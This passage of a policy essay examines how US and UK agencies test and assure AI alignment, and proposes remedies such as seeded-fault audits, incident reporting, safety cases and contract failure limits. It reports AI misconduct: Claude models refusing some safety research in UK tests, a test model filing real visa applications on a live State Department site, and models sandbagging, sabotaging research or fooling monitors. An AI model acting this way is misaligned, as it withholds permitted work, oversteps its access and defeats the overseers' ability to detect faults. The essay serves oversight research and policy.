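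The complaint about money is fair, but the other two are overstated. Trump assigned the assurance strategy to the director of national intelligence, the secretary of war and the director of the NSA, though making three officials responsible may not be much better than making no one responsible. The order to deploy within a month comes from Hegseth's January strategy and does not appear in the public text.

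Under President Biden, developers voluntarily submitted frontier models to civilian testers at NIST, the government's standards institute. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the new approach moves testing into the security agencies and makes assurance a term of the contract. An agency with few testers will find it much easier to get a supplier to promise in a contract that its model is steerable than to find out whether it is.

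### CAISI's forty evaluations

In May 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing institute, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that, including renegotiated deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, all five major American developers were taking part. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

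These tests cover hacking, biology and chemical weapons. Developers often give testers versions with weakened safeguards or none, to show what a model could do for a determined attacker. Those versions are the wrong ones for judging alignment, because the model that people will use may behave differently. An institute that mostly tests altered models will therefore learn more about what the technology can do than about how the product acts on its own.

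The 40 evaluations are also outputs in Wilson's sense. The Romanian news agency Mediafax notes that officials didn't say which models they had tested or what they had changed in the agreements. CAISI says its agreements support voluntary product improvements, and it may have prompted some important ones. But an outsider can't tell from the announcement whether any of the evaluations led a developer to delay a release or fix a fault.

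CAISI's position is weak. It has no permanent basis in law, and Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost his job as its director after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic. Later directors may therefore hesitate to give ministers or developers unwelcome results.

In March the institute agreed to work with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, on "guidelines and checklists" for other agencies, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. The partners also planned hands-on tests in agencies' ordinary work. Most of the intended users are civilian offices, so this is weak evidence about security agencies. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a second NIST project, which grades how well models perform in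 selected areas, so it too measures skill.

In October, NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency issued ten voluntary practices for developers, the closest American guidance to alignment. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they cover AI agents that undermine an operator's rules or safeguards without being instructed to. Under the practices, developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that they have contained the agent before it resumes work, and notify the government.

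That is sensible advice after the Hugging Face breach. If developers follow it, officials will hear about misbehaviour they would otherwise miss. But the practices are still only a document, and they cover only incidents during training and evaluation. They also can't help with misbehaviour that nobody notices.

### An assurance standard for the spy agencies

American law already requires the intelligence agencies to produce documents about AI. Under the U.S. Code's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, the director must keep up-to-date policies on how the agencies buy, build and use AI. Those policies must be consistent with the director's rules on documentation and audits.

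The rules being developed in 2026 were mostly about adoption and computer security. In March, Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* reported that officials were still developing the framework and its standards. CyberScoop's *ODNI tackles AI, threat hunting, app cybersecurity in year-one tech review* said the year's work had already led to policy standards for using AI in cyber defence. The two accounts may refer to different stages of one project. Much less is public about how an agency should decide whether to trust a model.

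The U.S. Intelligence Community's public list of guidance, on its *SI Ethics* page, includes a framework for governing AI and managing its risks in national security. The framework has the same title as one that accompanied Biden's 2024 memorandum, except for the new term "SI", for "super intelligence". Trump rescinded that memorandum and its "associated guidance" in June. If this is the same framework, someone renamed it after Trump had withdrawn it. Analysts may have clearer instructions on a classified network, but outsiders can't tell from the list which rules apply.

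The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Before the IC Trusts AI* argues that agencies need clear uses for AI, controlled access to data, measurable evaluations, audit trails and a named owner for each risk. All of these are worth having, and audit trails would help investigators. But an agency could have all of them and still not know whether a model has hidden objectives, if its evaluations couldn't detect them.

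### The September accord and the Senate bill

Alignment does appear by name in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, describes its four layers: the companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

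Only the first layer involves examining a model. The others review the checks themselves, as in Michael Power's account of auditing. Suppose a company's monitoring can't detect a model that behaves well only when observed. The internal team could confirm that the monitoring runs as designed, the auditor could truthfully agree, and the board committee could read two clean reports. A good auditor might plant a known fault to test the monitoring, but Kumari notes that the accord doesn't set a single test method or a common auditor. The companies will meet to work out standards themselves.

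Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors, under a headline about a "giant loophole" in the deal. She runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would gain if they were required. Her question is still a good one, because a company that chooses its own auditor can avoid the strict ones.

Trump called this approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The approach fits the prediction that government will leave alignment to developers, although the president made the choice and no agency had to refuse anything. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with a report on risks and opportunities due 120 days later, in early February 2027.

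The quickest visible change that autumn was in vocabulary. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. Within weeks CAISI became CAISSI, and the NSA's AI Security Center also changed its name. Unlike alignment, renaming is a task that officials can complete and prove they have completed.

#### Certificates every 90 days

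In October, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would impose binding duties on companies that sell AI to the Pentagon. The bill covers contractors with deals worth at least $100 million, subject to further conditions (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). These contractors would have to tell the Pentagon about their security measures, who has access to their models' internal parameters, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting.

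Contractors would also have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete. Eight companies agreed in May to put their models on the Pentagon's classified networks. If all eight met the bill's conditions, the department would receive at least 32 certificates a year. Every certificate could be truthful and still omit faults that the companies hadn't found. The prediction of ritual compliance seems most likely to come true here, because a dated signature is much easier to check than a model's alignment.

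The duty to report incidents is more promising. Companies would have 72 hours to report events such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report worrying behaviour. These reports could give the Pentagon evidence that it can't collect itself. But the seven days begin only when a company discovers that the problem is "material", so a company that is slow to discover this would have longer to report. Anthropic isn't among the eight companies because its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude continues.

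### Britain's rules and Britain's tests

Britain's defence ministry published JSP 936, its rules on dependable AI, in November 2024. Each main part of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams must assess a system's ethical risks, record how they are dealing with them and keep the assessment up to date. Riskier projects need approval from more senior people. The rules build on five principles that the ministry adopted in 2022, including human responsibility, understanding and reliability.

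JSP 936 therefore creates documents and calls for testing. Its requirements resemble those that failed on the Nimrod. Whether the AI assessments are better depends on whether an unfavorable one ever stops a project, which the text of the rules can't show.

The AI Security Institute tests alignment more directly. In one published case study, it gave four frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, the role of coding assistant inside an AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage. The two Claude models often refused to help with some of the safety work, though their users would presumably have wanted that help. They could also tell the tests from real use when asked, so this result, like all such results, may not show how models behave in real use. Institute researchers also co-authored Li and colleagues'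 study of how well models recognise tests.

The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers. It started in 2025 with £15 million from the government and partners, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. Some of the research may produce nothing for years. An agency that had fully retreated to measurable dangers would be unlikely to fund it, so the project is the best evidence against the prediction of substitution. But the institute's priorities could still shift, as its 2025 name change suggests.

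The British arrangement also has a gap. The institute knows most about hidden objectives, but the ministry approves military systems, relying largely on assessments by its own project teams. An institute finding could reach a defence official in time, but JSP 936 would be more useful if it required the official to read it.

### Plans, practice and secrecy

Many of these programmes exist mainly as instructions. The table gives what each one had visibly produced by the autumn of 2026.

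| Programme | Visible practice | Mainly produces | Hidden or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon AI strategy | Models on classified networks and in use in war | Adoption figures | What the board has waived; the state of the seven projects |
| Mystic Depot | A request for proposals | Scores for skill, teamwork and resistance to attack | Who won, and whether anyone uses it |
| Executive Order 14409 | A finished framework | Scores for hacking ability | The framework, the threshold and the models it covers |
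| NSPM-11 | Orders with deadlines | Strategies and test methods | The classified annex and any classified methods |
| CAISI agreements | More than 40 evaluations | Evidence of dangerous abilities | Which models, what results and what changed |
| Spy agencies' AI standards | Policies and a public list of guidance | Documents | How agencies decide to trust a model |
| White House accord | Six company signatures | Audits and reports to boards | Which auditors, using which tests |
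| Senate bill | A proposal | Certificates and incident reports | Not law when introduced in October |
| JSP 936 | Rules in force since 2024 | Risk assessments and approvals | How many projects it has stopped |
| UK AI Security Institute | Published tests and research grants | Some direct evidence on alignment | Unpublished tests of new models |

Governments publish their strategies but keep most test results secret, so the public record would consist mostly of strategy documents even if the secret testing were excellent. Outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA has engineers testing models for hidden objectives on a classified network or only handles paperwork. If it does run such tests, the impression that officials mainly measure hacking ability is wrong.

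Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A developer could train a model on published test questions, and an enemy could learn from published weaknesses. Knowing when a voluntary framework starts, or how many models have failed a test, seems less useful to an enemy. Secrecy also spares agencies the embarrassment that pushes some of them to improve. The Pentagon's missed demonstrations became public only because somebody remembered the deadline in an unclassified memo.

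### Orders for speed

The simplest explanation for why the Pentagon scrapped so many procedures is that Hegseth wanted speed, which he said openly. He described military AI as a race and told staff to weigh risks as if they were at war. Wilson's theory concerns managers who add rules because outsiders might blame them. It does little to explain a political chief who promises to protect people when they break the rules, or at least when they waive them.

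Hidden results could still explain why testing was such an easy target. An official who brings a model into service can count its users, but a tester who wants another month can't point to the disaster it would prevent, because if she is right the disaster will never happen. In this account, politicians gave the order, and the testers couldn't defend their work because they couldn't show its benefits.

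The evidence for that account is mixed. In its favour, the same administration that halved the test office expanded tests for hacking, where results are easy to demonstrate. But there was also a more direct reason for those tests. According to Crowell & Moring, the president seems to have ordered them in reaction to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models.

Other facts favour the simpler explanation, that Hegseth seems to have gone after whatever slowed things down. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation also tests ordinary weapons, and anyone can see whether a missile hits its target. If hidden results made offices vulnerable, an office with so many visible results should have been fairly safe. Hegseth's list of blockers also includes hiring and data sharing, whose results aren't especially hard to observe.

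His strategy still requires paperwork, including monthly reports on speed and impact, a ranking of AI projects, and quarterly progress reports on new ways of fighting. Anyone who refuses a data request from the Chief Digital and AI Office must justify the refusal within seven days. The emphasis has shifted from forms about whether a system is safe to forms about how quickly it arrived. This shift is consistent with the broader idea that agencies manage by what they can see, but it contradicts the narrower prediction that they will keep relying on safety checklists.

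It also makes the theory look hard to disprove, since both more procedure and less procedure could count as support. A change of leadership would give a cleaner test. If orders for speed are what weakened testing, it should recover once a later secretary stops demanding speed and offers to restore the testers' budget. If the offices stayed small because nobody could show Congress what another hundred testers would achieve, hidden results would be the better explanation.

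## Ways to give agencies better evidence about alignment

If someone secretly gave a testing office ten faulty models and counted how many it found, the office would have a result to show Congress. Other remedies would collect evidence from real accidents, make developers defend their claims in front of critics, or change who does the testing. Each would let managers see something they can't see now, but any of them could become routine paperwork.

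### Planting faults for testers to find

In a seeded-fault test, one group trains a hidden fault into a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model whose hidden objective was to score well without doing its tasks properly. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours on its own.

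Britain's AI Security Institute and its partners got a much worse result. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of three or four evaluators five models, two of which hid some of their abilities. The evaluators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They missed one of the two models that were hiding abilities and wrongly accused all three of the others, so they classified only one correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they found the one they had missed. But they still classified only two of the five correctly, which is no better than accusing every model.

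Faults that nobody has tried to hide are much easier to find. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the kind of audit that Anthropic cites as evidence that its models are unlikely to sabotage the company. One researcher, working with an automated agent, had two hours to tell three saboteurs from two sound models, and classified all five correctly. The agent alone flagged only one saboteur. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but left this evidence out when it summarised thousands of them. An official who reads only a test report's summary could miss a saboteur for the same reason.

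Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger comparison with 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. They let an AI agent make ten guesses about each model's behaviour and counted a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58% with the best additional tool. Averaged over all the tools, success ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on how the researchers planted the behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) likewise cites evidence that findings from such models depend strongly and unpredictably on how they were trained.

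An agency may also have to judge safety research that an AI system carried out. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, November 2026), a human expert stood in for a misaligned AI researcher, carrying out 10 projects honestly and producing 12 sabotaged versions. Twenty-five auditors spent up to 90 minutes on each project they received, with its full record, AI assistance and the freedom to run experiments. They fully identified the planted flaw in only 17% of cases and were barely better than chance at telling sabotaged projects from honest ones.

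The best AI auditor, Claude Fable 5.1, fully identified 32% of the flaws, though its lead over the humans could be due to chance. Using more auditors also helped. When partial answers received half credit, a single human auditor scored 21.9% on average, the better of two scored 33.9%, and the best of everyone who audited a project (three to six people) scored 47%. Achieving these gains in practice would require someone who can pick the right diagnosis out of several wrong ones.

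#### What finding 6 of 10 is worth

Suppose an institute's testers find 6 of 10 planted faults. Take 1,000 models again, of which 100 are misaligned, and assume that 882 of the 900 aligned models pass the test. If real faults are as easy to find as the planted ones, 40 of the misaligned models also pass. A model with a clean report then has a 4.3% chance of being misaligned, compared with 10% before the test.

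Ten planted faults are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. If testers find 6 of 10, their true detection rate could be between about 26% and 88%, which puts the chance of misalignment after a clean report between 1.4% and 7.7%. If they found 60 of 100, that chance would be between 3.3% and 5.4%.

Planting more faults wouldn't help if real ones are harder to find. If the testers find 60% of planted faults but only 30% of real ones, the 4.3% becomes 7.4%. Testers in these exercises know there is probably something to find. Shenoy and colleagues, for example, told their auditors that half the projects were sabotaged. People can also only plant faults they have thought of. Sheshadri and colleagues add that training a single behaviour into a model changes a small, recognisable part of it, while a fault that emerges in ordinary training may be more diffuse.

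The result could also understate how often evaluators would catch a deceptive model. Taylor and colleagues point out that their models were deliberately trained to fool evaluators, so a model that became deceptive by accident might be easier to catch. They also decline to estimate a general detection rate from ten models and one team, which is a good reason not to use the British result in the calculation above.

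False alarms also matter. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1% of research projects were sabotaged, about 1.6% of the projects their auditors flagged would actually be sabotaged. An agency that followed up every warning would spend nearly all its time on innocent projects, so a fair test needs sound models as well as faulty ones.

Seeded faults move testing from procedural work towards production work, because a manager can count what the testers find as well as what they do. But the count covers only planted faults, and a director whose budget depends on it has a reason to choose easy ones. Testers would also learn to recognise faults that the institute used every year. An outside body should therefore plant new faults each time and vary how it plants them. This is expensive because people can't search for the same fault again once they know the answer.

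### Incident reports and independent investigators

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy didn't load, so the model found the real one (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of the applications, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

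The White House's Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. Existing laws had missed or only partly covered the Hugging Face breach, the year's best-known case. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation.

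Incident reports give an agency some of the outcome data that testing can't, which moves the use of AI in the field towards craft work. A manager who never reads the daily logs can still learn that a model harmed someone, and investigators can work out why. Aviation has relied on reporting and investigation for decades. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues from this experience that airlines, regulators and accident investigators have to be separate organisations, because otherwise operators tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them. Michael's department is a large user of AI models, so it would be a poor choice to investigate the incidents as well as collect the reports.

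Proposals in Congress for an independent investigator include a board with subpoena power, described in ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, and a bipartisan plan, covered in DiMolfetta's *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (2026).

An agency also has to know which systems it runs. ExecutiveGov reports that auditors at the Department of Agriculture found 73 of its 82 identified uses of AI missing from its cybersecurity tracking system. An agency is unlikely to report every incident in systems its security staff don't know about.

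Two independent searches can give a rough idea of how many incidents go unreported. Suppose staff report 20 incidents in a year. Reviewers then search the same year's logs without seeing those reports and find 15 incidents, including 5 that staff had reported. Staff therefore reported a third of the incidents the reviewers found. If staff reported a third of all incidents, there were about 60, and neither group found about 30 of them. The true number is probably higher, since both groups are likely to miss the subtle ones.

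Reporting can also become a ritual, in which a department files every report on time and changes nothing. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) stresses that merely collecting information about incidents doesn't produce learning or reduce risk. If a department rewarded managers for reporting few incidents, it would soon get fewer reports, regardless of how its models behaved. An auditor could check whether reports lead to changes by picking ten old ones and asking what anyone did differently because of them.

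### Safety cases that somebody tries to break

Pistillo and Stix suggest that defence agencies could eventually require developers to write prototype safety cases for their models. A developer would have to argue that its model is unlikely to be misaligned, and that it is unlikely to cause harm even if it is misaligned.

The argument about harm is easier to test. Developers can limit a model's permissions, monitor what it does and require a person to approve important actions. In a control evaluation, a team plays the part of a misaligned model and tries to get past these safeguards. Pistillo and Stix note that the result means little unless the team is at least as good at getting past them as the model would be, and the safeguards work as well in real use as in the test.

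An agency can combine the two arguments by multiplying their probabilities. If a model that passed its tests has a 4.3% chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned model would get past the controls 5% of the time, the chance of harm is about 0.2%. But the 5% has to apply to misaligned models that have already passed the tests, and a model that fooled the testers may also be unusually good at fooling monitors. If such models got past the controls half the time, the chance of harm would be about 2.2%, ten times as high.

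An independent reviewer can look for weak steps like this one. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which serves much the same purpose as a safety case. METR disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and it pointed to minor misbehaviour that the assessment hadn't caught. An official who had read only Anthropic's report would have been more confident than the evidence justified. METR could recommend more research, but it had no power to delay the model.

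A safety case, like the defence ministry's 40-page risk assessment, moves approval from coping work towards procedural work. But a safety case can be worthless, as the one for the Nimrod aircraft was. The risk is greatest when the developer writes it after everyone has decided to buy the model.

The reviewer therefore needs the power to hold up approval, as under SUBSAFE. An agency could also test its reviewers by occasionally giving them a case with a deliberately broken step. Shenoy and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers given 90 minutes would often miss the broken step.

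### Audits with a stated level of confidence

"Independently audited" can mean three weeks of questioning a model or several years inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers of an audit know how much it could have found. Several authors work for organisations that already evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work but might also gain from more of it.

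| Level | Time and access | Rough cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model and some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the inner workings of key systems, samples of logs, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in systems they didn't sample; long-running concealment |
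| 3, high | Years; full access to every model, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous; unannounced inspections and checks on the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Completely new ways to evade the checks |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only the lowest audit level could be achieved immediately, and they recommended it as a minimum for all frontier developers. They wanted the most advanced companies to move to level 2 soon, and thought levels 3 and 4 might become possible during 2027 if serious investment began quickly. They call the costs very uncertain, but a level 2 audit of each of the eight companies that agreed to put models on the Pentagon's classified networks would cost at least about $8 million.

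A level 2 auditor reruns some of the developer's own tests, interviews staff about how they really make decisions, and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. The auditor can therefore find out whether the company did what it said, which makes supervising a developer on these claims close to production work.

The levels mainly describe how well an audit can detect mistakes and deception by a company. With alignment, a model could also deceive an honest company. Auditors at level 2 would look for models that hide their abilities, but the British evaluators, who also had access to models' internals, mostly got the answers wrong. Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques among the uncertainties that remain even at level 3. An agency could therefore be highly confident in a developer's honesty and still know little about its model's goals.

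They also warn that it is easy to audit "what is most legible" instead of what carries the most risk. An auditor might examine a well-behaved public chatbot while the company's own engineers use a different model with much wider permissions. Developers also release new versions every few months, so a slow audit could be out of date before anyone reads it. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true.

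Payment is another weak point, because an auditor that depends on developers' fees has a reason not to upset them. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed using federally funded research centres such as MITRE for the government's hacking benchmark, an approach that could also work for alignment. These centres work mainly for the government and already have secure buildings and technical staff. Using them would add some delay and leave the assessors dependent on the Pentagon, which may want good news about a model it has already bought.

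Audits could become more ritualised if they gained legal force. Caputo (2026) describes in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* how American courts came to check agencies' procedures because judges couldn't easily check the substance of technical decisions. He proposes "deference to audit", under which courts would look at whether an agency had audited its AI tools against set standards. That would give agencies a strong reason to pay for audits. But once a certificate protects an agency in court, its lawyers may care more about having the certificate than about what the audit could detect.

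### Limits fixed before testing starts

An agency that decides what counts as failure after seeing the results can usually find a reason to approve a model. In their memorandum of October 2025, Pistillo and Stix recommend that, before testing begins, American defence and intelligence agencies set acceptable failure rates and decide how many tests to run, with how much time and what access to the model. The tests would cover eight kinds of behaviour, including sabotage, intentional lying and attempts to disable oversight.

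The limit has to allow for chance. If an agency will accept one failure in 1,000 uses, 3 failures in 3,000 trials don't show that a model meets the limit, because its true failure rate could easily be as high as 0.26%. By the rule of three, the agency would need to see no failures in all 3,000 trials to be confident the model meets the limit. It should work this out before testing, when nobody yet has a favourite model to defend.

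Pistillo and Stix want agencies to test models in a laboratory first and then repeat the tests in realistic conditions. A ministry might start the model on document processing and unclassified information, and give it more sensitive work only if it behaves well. If the model does something suspicious, testers would take it back to the laboratory. Realistic tests should be harder for a model to recognise, though Pistillo and Stix admit that good ones are difficult to build and that testers would have to keep updating them.

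Pistillo and Stix's last proposal is to include the failure limits in the "success metrics" of Pentagon prototype agreements. The Pentagon signed such agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in June and July 2025, and a prototype that meets the agreed metrics can lead to a larger production contract. The proposal needs no new law, and the prospect of a larger contract would give developers a strong reason to allow the necessary tests. It would be especially useful for models adapted to classified work, because the public will probably never see them and outside researchers can't check them.

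Numerical limits make testing more like production work, because a manager can compare a result with a number. They also make it harder for an agency to quietly ignore bad results. But a developer that could lose a large contract has a reason to train its model to pass those specific tests, and officials whose own success depends on quick adoption may set the limit at a level their preferred model can meet.

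Pistillo and Stix concede that nobody can yet identify a precise threshold for scheming. They suggest using the rates to rule out clearly unacceptable models, which is more defensible than certifying the rest as aligned.

The contract also has to specify whose intentions define alignment. A model that follows its developer's rules against violating privacy might refuse or obstruct an intelligence agency's surveillance work. The developer could consider this aligned behaviour even though the agency considers it a failure.

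### A new agency or an old one

An agency with better evidence still has to want to find the faults. davekasten used to think that governments should meet a new threat with existing agencies, because they needed to move fast. Reading Wilson made him less sure, since existing agencies may resist a task that doesn't fit their culture, even with an unlimited budget for it. He mentions military services that accepted smaller budgets in return for less supervision by the Pentagon. He therefore suggests that governments might first try to create agencies that want the new job.

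His models are the wartime British Special Operations Executive (SOE) and the American Office of Strategic Services, which were energetic and inventive but made plenty of mistakes. One of SOE's mistakes is an awkward precedent here, because its staff wanted the job very much and still trusted reassuring messages written by an enemy. In the Netherlands, German intelligence captured SOE radio operators and used their sets to send false messages to London for well over a year. Some of the messages lacked the agreed security checks, but SOE kept sending agents, and the Germans captured them too.

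A new agency can hire people for the task and train them before other habits form. But it starts without the security clearances, political allies and access to classified systems that an old one has. It may also exaggerate the danger to justify its existence. davekasten thinks a more basic obstacle is that Congress may resist creating any new agency, and he says he doesn't know how to change that.

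A government could also let defence and intelligence agencies keep testing the models they use, and set up a small new body to plant faults for them to find and to investigate their incidents. Both jobs must be done by people independent of the testers. The new body would need far fewer people than an agency that did all the testing. Even a reluctant defence ministry would find it harder to neglect alignment if outsiders regularly measured how many faults it missed.

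Either kind of agency needs skilled staff who can report bad news without risking their jobs. Caputo notes that federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI while the government was reducing its expert workforce and making some career officials easier to dismiss. A tester whom a minister can dismiss at will takes a bigger risk by blocking a popular model. Better pay would help, as would promoting good engineers without requiring them to become managers.

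Testers also need time to follow a hunch. In Anthropic's experiment, average scores didn't distinguish two of the three saboteurs from the sound models. The researcher caught them by choosing suspicious transcripts and reading them himself, which a fixed checklist of scores wouldn't have required. Letting testers investigate this way gives them the freedom of craft workers.

Giving testers freedom can also protect those who no longer find any faults, and qualifications can become a formality. Regular tests with deliberately planted faults would help managers distinguish testers with good judgement from those who are only confident.

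### Costs, cooperation and what stays hidden

| Remedy | Where it moves the work | Main cost | What it needs from developers | What it can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded faults | Testing, towards production | Skilled time; 240 hours for five models in the British test | Little for openly available models, a lot for frontier ones | Faults unlike the planted ones |
| Incident reports | Use in the field, towards craft | Investigators and searches of logs | Prompt reports and complete records | Harm that nobody notices |
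| Safety cases | Approval, towards procedural | Expert reviewers | Most of the evidence | Mistakes that author and reviewer share |
| Graded audits | Supervision of developers, partly towards production | From $300,000 to several million dollars a year | Deep access | A model that deceives its own developer |
| Limits in contracts | Testing, towards production | Delay, and perhaps fewer suppliers | Willingness to accept the terms | Behaviour in conditions that nobody tested |
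| New agency and technical careers | Testing, towards craft | Salaries and political effort | Access to models | Whatever skilled testers still can't detect |

Agencies should probably start with seeded faults, because they need no developer's permission to use them. Both the British institute and Sheshadri and colleagues planted faults in Llama 3.3, a model that anyone can download. Testers who do well on Llama might do worse on a frontier model, but if they do badly on Llama, the agency has learned something important from a few weeks' work. Incident investigations should come next, because they are the only one of the six remedies that starts from what models did in real use.

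The other remedies depend more on the company's cooperation. A company can refuse to show auditors its internal models, and an agency that urgently needs the company's product may not be able to insist. Contract conditions give the agency the most power when several suppliers offer models that are almost equally good. If only one model can do the job, the agency can't credibly threaten to buy another.

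All six methods could miss a fault that first appears in conditions where the model hasn't been tested. Suppose a model summarises diplomatic cables honestly for three years and then, in the first week of a war, starts leaving out important ones. Nobody has planted a fault like this, and there are no earlier incidents to investigate. The safety case relies on peacetime evidence, and the auditors have correctly reported that the developer is honest. The model has met every limit in its contract, and skilled testers have never observed it during a war.
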